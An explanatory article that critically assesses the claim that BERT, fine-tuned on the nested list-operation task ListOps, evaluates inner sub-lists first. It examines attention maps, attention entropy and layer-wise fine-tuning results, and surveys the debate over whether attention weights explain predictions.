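# Does BERT solve nested list operations in stages? What its attention maps and token similarities show

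## What is the list-operation task, and what would solving it hierarchically mean?

ListOps is an artificial task for testing whether a neural network can handle nested structure. Each item is an expression made of list operators and digits, such as `[MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7] 0]`, and the network must give its value, which is always a single digit, here 9. A person would normally work from the inside out, first taking the smaller of 4 and 7, which is 4, and then the largest of 2, 9, 4 and 0, which is 9.

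Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues trained BERT on items of this kind and then examined the network's internals in *Opening the Black Box* (June 2023). BERT is a language model that Google published in 2018, and it had already been trained on English text. The researchers concluded that BERT solves the inner lists first, using a "hierarchical strategy" close to the human one, although its training on the task supplied only lists and final answers. Whether the conclusion holds depends on what a stage-by-stage solution would look like inside such a network, and on what else could produce the same answers.

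### The task and its purpose

Nangia and Bowman (2018) devised the task in *ListOps* to test whether networks that build their own parse trees can learn correct ones. Some networks of the time built trees for sentences without ever seeing a correct tree, learning only from whether they had classified the sentence correctly. They classified well, but their trees followed no recognisable grammar and changed from one training run to the next. The networks may not have needed a sensible parse to classify sentences, or they may have been unable to learn one. It is hard to tell which using natural language, because a sentence often has several valid parses and a classifier can do well without any of them. Nangia and Bowman therefore wanted a task with one correct parse, on which a network that missed the parse would fail.

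Each list is written in prefix notation, with the operator straight after the opening bracket and a closing bracket at the end. The original operators are MAX, MIN, MED (the median) and SUM_MOD, which adds the elements and keeps the last digit of the total. The median of an even number of elements can fall between two digits. *The Neural Data Router* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) uses a variant that rounds it down, so `[MED 4 8 5 [MAX 8 4 9]]` gives 6. Every list therefore evaluates to a digit from 0 to 9, which makes the task a ten-way classification where random guessing scores about 10%.

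A few terms will recur. A sub-list is a bracketed operation inside a larger one. The root operator is the outermost one, which stands first in the string and applies last. Reduction means replacing a sub-list by its value, and nesting depth is the number of operators on the longest chain from the root operator to an innermost sub-list. Ballout and colleagues illustrate the standard solution with an expression of depth 3 (SUM, MIN, MED):

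```
[SUM
    [MIN 0 1 [MED 5 2 1] 4]    (a sub-list with another one inside it)
    1 2                        (two plain digits)
    [MAX 1 5 4]                (a sub-list of digits only)
]
```

They reduce MED first, then MIN and MAX together, and SUM last:

```
[SUM [MIN 0 1 2 4] 1 2 [MAX 1 5 4]]
[SUM 0 1 2 5]
8
```

The innermost digits, sorted, are 1, 2, 5, so their median is 2. After 2 replaces the median list, the MIN list evaluates to 0 and the MAX list to 5. The sum 0 + 1 + 2 + 5 is 8, which the modulo step leaves unchanged because it is below ten.

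The list could also be solved in stages in a different order. The MAX sub-list contains only digits, so a solver could reduce it in the first step, together with MED. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), which uses ListOps, assigns operators to levels in this way. An operator with only digits as arguments is on the lowest level, and any other operator is one level above its highest sub-list. The illustration by Ballout and colleagues instead orders operators by their distance from the root operator. Anyone looking for stages inside a network should allow for both orders.

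A solver could also skip the deepest reduction in this example and still answer 8. The MIN list already contains a 0, the smallest digit, so it comes to 0 whatever the MED sub-list gives. Csordás and colleagues noticed that MIN, MAX and MED can often yield their result without all of their arguments, so they built their own data in which an expression of depth K requires computation down to depth K. They point out that the two standard versions of ListOps don't strictly control depth.

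Nangia and Bowman argue that a network without a parse should struggle because it runs out of memory. Each operator needs very little memory. For MAX, the largest digit so far is enough. But a network that reads the string from left to right has to store the state of every list that has not yet closed. The memory it needs grows linearly with depth, so it eventually exceeds any fixed size. A network that follows the parse tree avoids this by handling one list at a time. In their experiments, a tree-structured network with the correct parses reached 98.7%, against 74.4% for the best left-to-right network, and *Ordered Memory* (2019) later reported 99.9% for a network that found the parse itself. The argument makes parsing the obvious route to a near-perfect score, but it is weaker for middling scores, since the left-to-right network got about three-quarters of the answers right without a parse.

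Ballout and colleagues took their data set-up from *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020), which had lengthened the ListOps sequences to as many as 2,000 tokens. The BERT study used sequences of 200 to 400 tokens. Because BERT failed to learn the modular addition, the group also made an easier version, modified ListOps, which replaces SUM and MED with FIRST and LAST. These return the first and last elements of a list.

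That substitution changes the task because MAX, MIN, FIRST and LAST each pick out one of their elements, so in modified ListOps the value of every sub-list and the final answer are digits already in the input. A sum can be a digit that isn't in the input. A network could therefore "evaluate" a sub-list in modified ListOps just by marking one of its digits.

### BERT, as far as the question requires it

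*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two sizes of the model. Ballout and colleagues used the smaller one, BERT-base, which has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters. It represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, and each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer.

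The layers are those of the transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. Its central operation is attention. From each token's hidden state the layer computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the operation is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

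where d_k is the length of a key. For a single token i, the layer multiplies its query with the key of every token j, scales the products, and turns them by the softmax function into positive weights that add up to 1. These are the attention weights. The token then receives the sum of all value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. (Ballout and colleagues print the formula without the square root. The scaling makes the weights more even but leaves their ranking for any one token unchanged.)

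Each layer of BERT-base runs this operation 12 times in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own learned matrices. With 12 layers, this gives 144 tables of attention weights for a single input, and attention maps are made from these tables. After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately, so only attention passes information between tokens. To find the minimum of 9, 4 and 7, the network must therefore use attention at some layer to combine information about the three digits.

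BERT first learned its parameters from books and the English Wikipedia, largely by predicting hidden tokens from the text on both sides. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the parameters using labelled examples of one task. BERT places a special token, [CLS], before the input, and a classifier predicts the answer from that token's hidden state after the last layer. The classifier is the only new component, and for ten possible answers it is a matrix of 10 × 768 weights. Any information about the list that the classifier uses must therefore reach the [CLS] position by layer 12. The label is only the final digit, so training does not directly reward computing the correct value of a sub-list. *The Confidence Shortcut*, by contrast, describes a model that has to output the value of every operation.

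BERT processes all the tokens of a list in parallel. Each position can draw on every position in the layer below, to its left and to its right, so the last bracket of a list is available in layer 1, just as the root operator is. The steps of the computation are the layers, and there are 12 of them whether the list has 20 tokens or 400. Saying that BERT solves the inner lists first can therefore only mean that the values of inner sub-lists are available in lower layers than the values of the lists around them, which could be tested.

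### Three ways to get the answer

Take `[MAX 2 [MIN 9 4 7] 3]`, which comes to 4.

Under **staged evaluation**, a lower layer reduces `[MIN 9 4 7]` to 4, and a higher layer takes the maximum of 2, 4 and 3. Transformers can work this way. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) set the parameters of a tiny transformer by hand so that it provably evaluates Boolean expressions in stages. On each pass, the network counts opening and closing brackets to find the deepest sub-expressions, gathers the contents of each at its operator's position, looks up the result and writes it there. It blanks the tokens it has used and leaves the rest unchanged. An expression of depth d takes d passes. When trained from random parameters on shallow expressions, the same architecture scored 100% on ListOps.

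Csordás and colleagues obtained something similar by training alone, in a transformer with extra machinery that lets a token wait unchanged until its inputs are ready. In one of their examples, as they read the attention maps, the network copied the result of an innermost MAX to the operator's position in step 1, and the MIN that depended on it got its result in step 6. Meanwhile, the network processed an unrelated sub-list. They argue that such a network should have at least as many layers as the expression has levels. BERT has neither their waiting mechanism nor the repeated, identical passes of Ito and colleagues, so these networks show what staged evaluation looks like but don't make it likely that BERT does it.

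A **left-to-right running computation** goes through the string once and keeps a partial result. After `[MAX 2` it holds 2. At `[MIN` it stores the 2 and the pending MAX and starts afresh, holding 9, then 4, then still 4 after the 7. At the closing bracket it retrieves the 2 and takes the larger of 2 and 4, which is 4. The final 3 doesn't change the result. This suits a recurrent network, which processes tokens one by one. In BERT, the hidden state at each token's position would come to hold the result up to that token. With 12 layers and 200 or more tokens, every layer would have to advance the computation by many tokens, so only some compressed form of it is plausible.

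A **shortcut** is a rule that often gives the right answer without evaluating the nested structure. Here, "take the largest digit" gives 9, and "apply the root operator to the digits outside the inner brackets" gives 3. Some shortcuts are always correct for the lists they apply to. For example, if the root operator is FIRST and a digit comes right after it, that digit is the answer. A network could also use a shortcut on some lists and evaluate the nested structure of others.

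*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) showed how to test such candidate procedures by writing each one out, working out which numbers it must store after each symbol, and looking for those numbers in the network. Doing the same for BERT gives the following.

| Method | Layers | Values stored for `[MAX 2 [MIN 9 4 7] 3]` | Errors |
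|---|---|---|---|
| Staged evaluation | Values appear in order of nesting, inner ones in lower layers | 4 for the sub-list, then 4 for the whole | More frequent with nesting depth; wrong answers fit a slip in one sub-list (7, if the network misjudges the minimum) |
| Running computation | Values appear in order of position, those near the start of the string in lower layers | 2; then 9, 4, 4 with the 2 in memory; then 4 | More frequent with the number of lists open at once |
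| Shortcut ("take the largest digit") | No order by nesting; depth makes no demand on the number of layers | 9, and no value for the sub-list | Wherever the rule and the structure disagree; here the answer 9 |

Staged evaluation and a running computation both produce the value of the sub-list, so finding a 4 in the hidden states would not distinguish them. Comparing two sub-lists of the same form and depth, one near the start of a long string and one near the end, would be more informative. Under staged evaluation, their values should appear at about the same layer, whereas a running computation should produce the earlier sub-list's value in a lower layer.

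The example is also ambiguous because the sub-list and the whole expression both come to 4, so a 4 inside the network could be either the reduced sub-list or the final answer. Changing the 2 to an 8 makes the final answer 8 and leaves the sub-list at 4, but then the shortcut that ignores inner brackets also gives the correct answer. This happens because the operators only pick out one of their elements. If the outer list's answer comes from the sub-list, the two values are the same, and if it comes from elsewhere, the sub-list's exact value hardly matters. Sums avoid this problem. `[SUM 5 [MIN 9 4 7] 3]` comes to 2, while its sub-list comes to 4, its largest digit is 9, and the outer digits alone give 8. But SUM is one of the operators that the BERT study had to drop from modified ListOps.

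A network can be hierarchical in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, it tracks which tokens belong to which brackets, but it could still apply a shortcut to those groups. The claim that BERT works through a list as a person does requires the strong sense, staged evaluation, in which the network computes the values of inner sub-lists in lower layers and uses them to compute the values of the outer ones.

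### Correct, present, used

Evidence for that stronger claim comes at three levels, and results at one level do not carry over to the next.

The lowest is that the network gives correct answers. An output of 4 for `[MAX 2 [MIN 9 4 7] 3]` is evidence against "take the largest digit" but is consistent with both of the other methods. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run very different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut. Accuracy is more informative when the candidate methods give different answers on the test lists.

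At the next level, the value of a sub-list is present in the hidden states. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from hidden states. If a probe could predict from the hidden state of the MIN token in layer 5 that the sub-list comes to 4, and could do the same for lists outside its training data, the information would be there. However, a powerful enough probe could work out the minimum itself from a hidden state that holds only the digits 9, 4 and 7, which is one reason Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes.

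Finding a value in the network does not show that the network uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this limitation to the method, because researchers train the probe after the network has finished learning, and the probe's score has no connection with the network's own predictions. Later layers may not use the value at all. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example in which the correct label Z is 0 or 1, and a model gives class zero a score of 0 and class one a score of Z − 2. The second score is always negative (−2 or −1), so the model always predicts class zero, even though the correct label can be recovered from that score without error.

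To show that the network uses a piece of information, researchers have to intervene, which means changing something inside the network during a run and seeing whether the output changes. In the running example, they could take the hidden state of the MIN token from a run on `[MAX 2 [MIN 9 6 7] 3]`, where the sub-list comes to 6, and insert it at the same place in a run on the original list. If the answer changes from 4 to 6, the network is using the state's information about the sub-list. Researchers can also remove the information and see whether accuracy drops. Barez and colleagues warn that if it doesn't drop, this proves little, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere or have another route to the answer. The swap test depends on picking the right layer and token.

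Ballout and colleagues trained no probes in this sense, though they call their tasks "novel probing tasks", and they changed no hidden states during a run. They argue that BERT evaluates the operations in stages based on its accuracy, its attention weights and the similarity between its tokens' hidden states.

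## What do BERT's attention maps show, layer by layer?

Ballout and colleagues describe stages in BERT's attention weights. Tokens attend mostly to their neighbours in the lower layers, to the operator of their own sub-list in the middle layers, and to the digit that is the answer in the upper layers. In layer 10, the digits that stand out are often the values of the sub-lists, and the researchers conclude that BERT simplifies the list in that layer.

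### The network and the display

The group fine-tuned all of BERT-base's roughly 109 million parameters on ListOps and on modified ListOps. They used 98,000 sequences for training and 2,000 for testing. The model got 95.1% of the modified lists right but only 61.6% of the original ones. The attention maps show much shorter lists, about 20 to 40 symbols long, that use the modified ListOps operators.

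The maps come in two forms. One draws a line from each token to the tokens it attends to, as in the display tool presented in *EXBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2020). The other is a heatmap, a grid in which each row shows where one token attends and each column shows how much attention one token receives. A bright column marks a token that many others attend to.

Besides [CLS], BERT adds a separator, [SEP], at the end of a list. Both special tokens tend to attract so much attention that little else is visible. Ballout and colleagues hid them and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1 again, which is an option in exBERT. The displayed weight from token i to token j is then

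$$\tilde{\alpha}_{ij}=\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{i,\mathrm{CLS}}-\alpha_{i,\mathrm{SEP}}}$$

If a digit gives 0.9 of its attention to the special tokens and 0.06 to an operator, the picture shows 0.6 for the operator.

The correction can be large. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT-base, before any fine-tuning, on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that more than half of all attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP]. They estimated that changing this attention would barely affect BERT's predictions, and suggested that a head attends to [SEP] when its function doesn't apply to the current token. If so, hiding [SEP] removes little useful information. But the rescaling gives tokens for which the head was inactive as much influence on the map as tokens for which it was active. A column can therefore look bright because many tokens gave it most of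 the little attention they had left. Ballout and colleagues don't report how much attention the special tokens received in their list networks.

### From neighbours to operators

Their first example comes to 8:

```
[MAX 2 3
    [MIN 1 5 6 1 2]    (comes to 1)
    1
    [FIRST 1 4 2]      (comes to 1)
    8
]
```

In layers 1 to 4, tokens attend to their neighbours whether or not a bracket lies between them. The researchers suggest that these layers compute each token's position in the sequence.

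BERT already attended to neighbouring tokens before it was trained on lists. Clark and colleagues found nine heads in the original network that give more than half of their attention, on average, to the next or the previous token, and six of the nine are in layers 1 to 4. Fine-tuning also tends to change attention little in the lower layers. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) compared BERT's attention before and after fine-tuning on seven language tasks, and the last two layers changed most on six of them. So the first stage is probably left over from BERT's training on English.

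In layers 5 and 6, attention begins to follow the brackets. In the example, the outer 2 attends to MAX, the five digits of the MIN sub-list attend to MIN, and the digits 1, 4 and 2 attend to FIRST. Some brackets attend to their operator as well. The researchers note one exception, the outer 3, which doesn't attend to MAX. They then show a heatmap of layer 6 for a longer list with five operators. The map has five blocks, one for each operator:

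```
[LAST 2 3 4 5          (block 1)
    [MAX 3 9 1 1 7]    (block 2)
    [MIN 9 5 0 8 2]    (block 3)
    [MAX 1 5 8 3 5]    (block 4)
    [MIN 1 0 2 3 5]    (block 5)
]
```

Within each block, the operator's column is the brightest.

These five blocks could come from a network that is hierarchical in the weak sense, meaning that it tracks which tokens belong to which brackets, or from a simpler rule in which tokens attend to the nearest operator on their left. In the LAST list, the four outer digits come directly after LAST and before any sub-list, so every digit's own operator is also the nearest one to its left. The first example could separate the two rules because its outer 1 and its 8 both belong to MAX, but the nearest operator to the left of the 1 is MIN, and for the 8 it is FIRST. For layer 6, the researchers name only the 2 as attending to MAX and don't mention the 1 or the 8,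 so their reported results for this layer fit both rules.

Clark and colleagues had a similar problem with English grammar, where related words are often next to each other. For each head, they measured how often the word that received the most attention was the grammatically correct one, and compared the result with the best fixed rule, such as "pick the next word". One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, against 40.0% for the fixed rule, so it had learned something about grammar. Another head linked the nouns in compounds with 70.4% accuracy, barely above the 70.2% achieved by picking the next word. For lists, the equivalent would be the share of digits that attend most to their own operator, compared with the share for which the nearest operator on the left is the right one. The most informative digits would be those that follow a closed sub-list.

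### From operators to answers

From layer 7 onwards, according to Ballout and colleagues, most of the attention in most layers goes to the correct answer, and a reader could predict BERT's output from the maps alone. They illustrate this with the 8 of the first example in layers 10, 11 and 12. The illustration shows only the attention that the answer receives, and they acknowledge that other tokens receive some too. (The 8 is also the largest digit in the list, so a shortcut would pick it as well.)

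Layer 10 is the centre of their argument. They first use this list:

```
[FIRST 2 3
    [MAX 1 5 6 1 2]    (comes to 6)
    0
    [MIN 1 0 2]        (comes to 0)
]
```

Reducing both sub-lists leaves `[FIRST 2 3 6 0 0]`, and the answer is 2. In layer 10, the five digits of this simplified list receive the most attention, and the 2 receives more than any other. The 6 is the one inside the MAX sub-list, and one of the two zeros is inside the MIN sub-list.

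BERT doesn't need either sub-list to answer. The root operator is FIRST and a digit follows it directly, so nothing after the 2 matters. The same is true of most of the LAST list, where only the final sub-list counts:

| Sub-list | Value | Digit that stands out in layer 10 | Does the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[MAX 3 9 1 1 7]` | 9 | 9 | No |
| `[MIN 9 5 0 8 2]` | 0 | 0 | No |
| `[MAX 1 5 8 3 5]` | 8 | 8 | No |
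| `[MIN 1 0 2 3 5]` | 0 | 0, the most attended token overall | Yes |

The unnecessary highlights support the researchers' reading. A network that reduced every sub-list, whether or not the root operator needed it, would produce highlights like these, just as a person working mechanically from the inside out would write down the 6 and the 0 before reaching FIRST. If BERT had learned only "for FIRST, take the next digit", there would be no reason for the 6 in the MAX sub-list to stand out.

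But the same highlights can't show that BERT uses the values of sub-lists. The correct answer to the FIRST list is 2 regardless of the MAX sub-list's value, and three of the four values in the LAST list don't affect the answer. At most, these examples suggest that the values are present. Even then, BERT may be doing less than this suggests, since extra attention to the largest digit after MAX and the smallest after MIN is enough to produce the highlights.

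The order of the layers also fits poorly with the staged account, under which the values of the sub-lists should stand out in lower layers than the answer. The researchers report that the answer already dominates from layer 7, while the values of the sub-lists are clearest in layer 10. BERT might still work in stages, working out the sub-lists in layers 7 to 9 without those digits ever receiving the most attention. The answer could also stand out early because, in the example used for layers 7 to 12, it is an outer digit that needs no reduction. Lists whose answer lies inside a sub-list would be a better test, especially deeper ones. The three lists described so far have a nesting depth of only 2, so none contains an inner sub-list whose value could appear before that of a sub-list around it.

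In one example from Ballout and colleagues, the answer, an 8, is inside a sub-list, and the most attended tokens in layer 10 match the simplified list except for a missing 0. They say this pattern is common but doesn't always occur, and in the LAST list they claim it for "most blocks". In layer 12, the pattern disappears. The answer still receives much of the attention, but so do irrelevant digits, such as the 2 and the 3 in the final sub-list of the LAST example. The researchers call this noise.

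All of these observations come from a handful of chosen lists. The group did not count how often a sub-list's value is its most attended digit in layer 10 across the 2,000 test lists. Hoover and colleagues recommend exBERT for forming and refining hypotheses, which researchers can later check with "robust statistical tests on a global level". Such a check is feasible, since Kovaleva and colleagues labelled about 400 attention maps by hand, trained a classifier on them, and used it to estimate how common each pattern was across up to 1,000 examples per task.

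Lists would not need a classifier, because a short program can compute the value of every sub-list. One baseline is random choice, which picks the value one time in five in a sub-list of five different digits. BERT before fine-tuning would be a second baseline. A separate count for the lists that BERT gets wrong would also be useful, because if the highlighted digits are the products of its computation, some wrong answers should come with a wrong highlight.

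### How focused the attention is

To support their reading, Ballout and colleagues measured the entropy of the attention weights, which expresses how widely a token spreads its attention. For token i it is

$$H_i=-\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\log\alpha_{ij}$$

They describe the entropy formula in words but leave out the minus sign. *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) gives the full formula and averages the entropy over tokens and heads to get one figure per layer. The entropy is 0 if a token gives all its attention to one token, and log n if it spreads its attention evenly over n tokens. With four tokens and natural logarithms, weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of about 0.17, while four equal weights give 1.39.

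The researchers plotted the entropy of every head and the average for each layer, using two of the short lists and one long list from the validation data. Layer 6 had the lowest average on both short lists, and layer 10 was also low. On the long list, the lowest values were mainly in layers 6, 10 and 11. The researchers conclude that layer 6 specialises in finding the sub-lists and layer 10 in picking out their values. The last layer has broad attention, which they attribute to BERT combining all the tokens to predict the answer.

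The dips are less specific to particular layers than this suggests. On the short lists, entropy is low from layer 6 to layer 11, so the layers in between are focused too. On the long list, layer 11 has some of the lowest entropy, although the researchers don't assign it a task of its own. Entropy also doesn't depend on which token receives the attention. It is 0 whether every token in a layer attends to the correct digit or to the same irrelevant bracket.

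A bigger problem is that the study has no entropy figures for BERT before fine-tuning. Clark and colleagues found that the original network already has its broadest attention in some heads of the lower layers. In its last layer, attention from [CLS] has an entropy of 3.89, equivalent to an even spread over about 49 tokens. They attribute this to one of BERT's original training tasks, in which the network used [CLS] to judge whether one passage followed another. *Federated pretraining and fine tuning of BERT using clinical notes* (2020) also reports that attention entropy in BERT-base falls with depth before any fine-tuning. Networks that don't solve lists can also have a broad last layer. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes one in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that also has 12 layers.

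So much of the curve, with its broad start, focused middle and broad end, may have been there before BERT was trained on lists. Running the same lists through the network before and after fine-tuning and comparing the two curves would test this. If the dips at layers 6 and 10 appeared only after fine-tuning, they would be evidence that BERT learned something from the task, though they wouldn't show what.

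### Training layer 10 or layer 12

To save computation, researchers usually fine-tune only the last layer and freeze the rest. Because the attention maps looked clearer in layer 10 than in layer 12, the last layer, the group trained two further versions of BERT, one updating layer 10 and the other updating layer 12. In both versions, they also trained the normalisation layers, small components throughout the network that rescale each token's vector. This reduces the number of trained parameters from 109 million to about 7 million.

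Layer 10 did better on both tasks, with 86.1% against 80.8% on modified ListOps and 54.5% against 52.8% on ListOps. The first gap is 106 of the 2,000 test lists, which is too large to be explained by the choice of test lists. The second is 34 lists, or about one standard error if the two accuracies are treated as coming from separate samples, so it could easily be chance. The group reports one accuracy for each setting, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between training runs.

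Even the larger gap can be explained without assuming that BERT simplifies lists. If training alters how the digits combine in layer 10, layers 11 and 12 can process the new vectors further and pass the result to [CLS], whereas a change in layer 12 can affect the answer only through what [CLS] collects in that layer. Layer 10 would have this advantage on many tasks.

Training only the top layers also tends to work badly in other models and on other tasks. *DiaBlo* (2025) trained one block of eight layers at a time in Llama3-8B, a 32-layer language model. Accuracy on school mathematics problems was 60.67% for the lowest block, 58.92% and 40.47% for the next two, and 31.63% for the highest. On similar problems, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training the middle of the network worked best and training only the top fifth worked poorly. There are exceptions,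 such as *Fine-Tuning Models for Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2026), where the last layer worked best. These models and training methods differ from the BERT study's, but the results make it unsurprising that layer 12 did worse.

Unfortunately, the group compared only two layers. If layer 10 is special because BERT simplifies the list there, it should also give higher accuracy than layers 8, 9 and 11. If accuracy rose steadily from layer 12 down to layer 6, the pattern in layer 10 would not explain the result.

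The BERT study also lacks a version in which only the normalisation layers and the classifier are trained. The normalisation layers have only about 40,000 parameters, including the output layer, but they change the vectors from which the next layer computes its queries and keys, so a frozen layer's attention can still change during training. The BERT study took the strategy from *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, in which Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze all of GPT-2's attention and feed-forward layers and trained it on ListOps. Training only the output layer gave 15%, and adding the normalisation layers raised this to 36%. BERT reached 38.3% when they also trained the input layer and the position information. Their sequences differed from those of the BERT study, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

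*Exploring BERT Parameter Efficiency on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset v2.0* (2020) did include this baseline, on a question-answering task. BERT's F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answers, was 53.1 with only the normalisation and output layers trained, 65.9 with one full layer added, and 76.3 with all twelve. Training a full layer probably adds a good deal on lists too, but layer 10 can't account for all of the 86.1%.

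Another problem is that the attention maps come from a network in which training changed all twelve layers. A network trained only in layer 10 may solve the lists differently, so its accuracy is weak evidence of where the first network simplifies them. A more direct test would be to disable the attention in layer 10 of the fully trained network. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled attention in individual layers of BERT on language tasks by making a layer's attention weights equal for all tokens. The effect was hard to predict, and on one task disabling the first layer raised the score by 3.2 points. If disabling layer 10 on lists lowered accuracy much more than disabling its neighbours, that would at least show that the attention in this layer matters for the answer.

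### Tic-tac-toe

Ballout and colleagues also report a task on which the maps fail. They fine-tuned BERT to name the winner of a finished game of tic-tac-toe. The input was the three-by-three board written on a single line, with x, o or a dash for each square and a vertical bar between rows. BERT was right 100% of the time. When the winner had filled a horizontal line, the attention was on the three winning squares. When the line was vertical or diagonal, the attention was not on those three squares, although most of it still went to some of the winner's squares.

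The researchers suggest that writing the board as a line makes vertical and diagonal patterns harder for BERT to recognise. But BERT also named the winner in games with those patterns, so the information it needed reached the classifier, though the maps didn't show how. The researchers acknowledge that the attention may be present but unclear in the maps.

In the written-out board, the three squares of a horizontal line are adjacent, while those of a vertical line are four positions apart. The maps were easy to read only where the relevant tokens were adjacent. The digits of an innermost sub-list are also adjacent, so although the maps are clear for short lists, they may not be when BERT has to combine distant tokens.

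BERT may have identified the winner by counting marks rather than detecting lines. Counting is enough if x always moves first and every game ends with a win, because x then has one more mark than o when x wins and the same number when o wins.

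## Can attention maps identify the algorithm a network runs on nested input?

Attention maps alone can't identify the algorithm a network runs on nested input. Networks can match nested brackets almost perfectly while their attention maps show no sign of the nesting, and a map can show a clear pattern that the network doesn't need. One reason is that an attention weight doesn't measure how much one token influences another.

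### Weight and influence

What a token receives from another depends on the attention weight and on the vector that the weight multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of an attention head for token i as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

where x_j is the hidden state of token j and f(x_j) is its value vector after multiplication by the head's output matrix. The contribution of token j is the whole product, so a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. Suppose that in some head the MIN token of `[MIN 9 4 7]` attends as follows (the numbers are invented):

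| Token | Attention weight | Length of f(x) | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.30 |

The map would show a bright 4, which is the correct minimum, although the 4 contributes least.

The example is extreme. Kobayashi and colleagues measured vector lengths in BERT-base, before fine-tuning, on 992 Wikipedia sequences. Within a head, the lengths typically varied by about 22% around their average, although in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. For the separator [SEP], large weights tended to go with short vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the heavy attention it receives adds little. For ordinary tokens, weight and length were almost unrelated (−0.06). If the same holds for lists, a digit that is much brighter than its neighbours usually contributes more, but a small difference in brightness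 is weak evidence that it does.

The other difficulty is that each layer mixes information from different tokens. In layer 1, attention to the 4 collects information about the digit 4 and its position. From layer 2 onwards, the vector at that position also contains information that earlier layers brought from other tokens. By layer 10, where the values of sub-lists stand out in the BERT study, nine layers have done this mixing. A bright 6 in the map may mean that other tokens are collecting the digit 6, or that they are collecting other information stored there, such as a partial result for the whole list. Sub-list values may also be stored away from the digits. The hand-built network of Ito and colleagues writes the value of a sub-list at its operator's position, and if BERT did the same, its maps might highlight operators instead of digits.

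Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, measured the effect of this mixing on 1,800 English examples, again in BERT-base before fine-tuning. They calculated how strongly each head's output responds to small changes in the vectors entering its layer, and to small changes in the original input tokens. In 90% of heads, the attention weights had a correlation above 0.85 with the influence of the vectors entering the layer. Their correlation with the influence of the input tokens was much weaker. It was below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and its median was below 0.25 in the last four layers. So in the upper layers, attention weights still show which positions a head reads from, but they give little information about which input tokens the information came from.

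Pascual and colleagues found that [SEP] stores general context in the middle layers, although its vectors are short. A head that attends to [SEP] therefore gathers information from the whole input indirectly, which also makes it harder to justify the decision by Ballout and colleagues to hide [SEP].

In BERT-base, different sets of attention weights can give a head exactly the same output when the input has more than 64 tokens. Each value vector has 64 numbers, so with more tokens than that, some combinations of the vectors cancel out. Pascual and colleagues kept their inputs to 64 tokens because of this result, which came from Brunner and others. The short lists in the published attention maps avoid the problem, but the full-length lists of 200 to 400 tokens don't. The entropy that Ballout and colleagues plotted for one long list may therefore partly reflect differences in weights that have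 no effect on the head's output.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers first argued about these questions using simpler networks. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer over their hidden states. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

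Neither held consistently. The average rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets. In one film review, the network attended strongly to the word "waste" and classified the review as clearly negative. Jain and Wallace moved the attention to other words, mainly "was", and the prediction stayed the same. Even shuffling the attention weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

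When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent part with a component that processes each word separately, the correlations rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that the mixing of words in the hidden states had kept the correlations low, and BERT's hidden states mix words in the same way. But attention did matter when the network recognised diabetes in medical notes, where a few words determine the diagnosis. In lists, a single digit can determine the answer, so attention might be more informative there than in film reviews.

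In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the largest attention weight to zero in text classifiers with five or ten classes and rescaled the others. The decision stayed the same in more than 80% of cases, probably in part because several sentences of a text can each reveal its topic. Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the decision changed. Starting with the most attended items took fewer removals than a random order, but an order based on gradients often took fewer still. They concluded that attention is only a noisy predictor of an item's importance to the decision.

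Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace had found their alternative attention weights. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights for each text separately and left the rest of the network unchanged. A trained network might never produce such weights, because it computes attention with parameters that it learns together with all its others. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete networks to copy the original predictions while attending as differently as possible from the original network. They succeeded, but the attention differed less than in Jain and Wallace's experiments.

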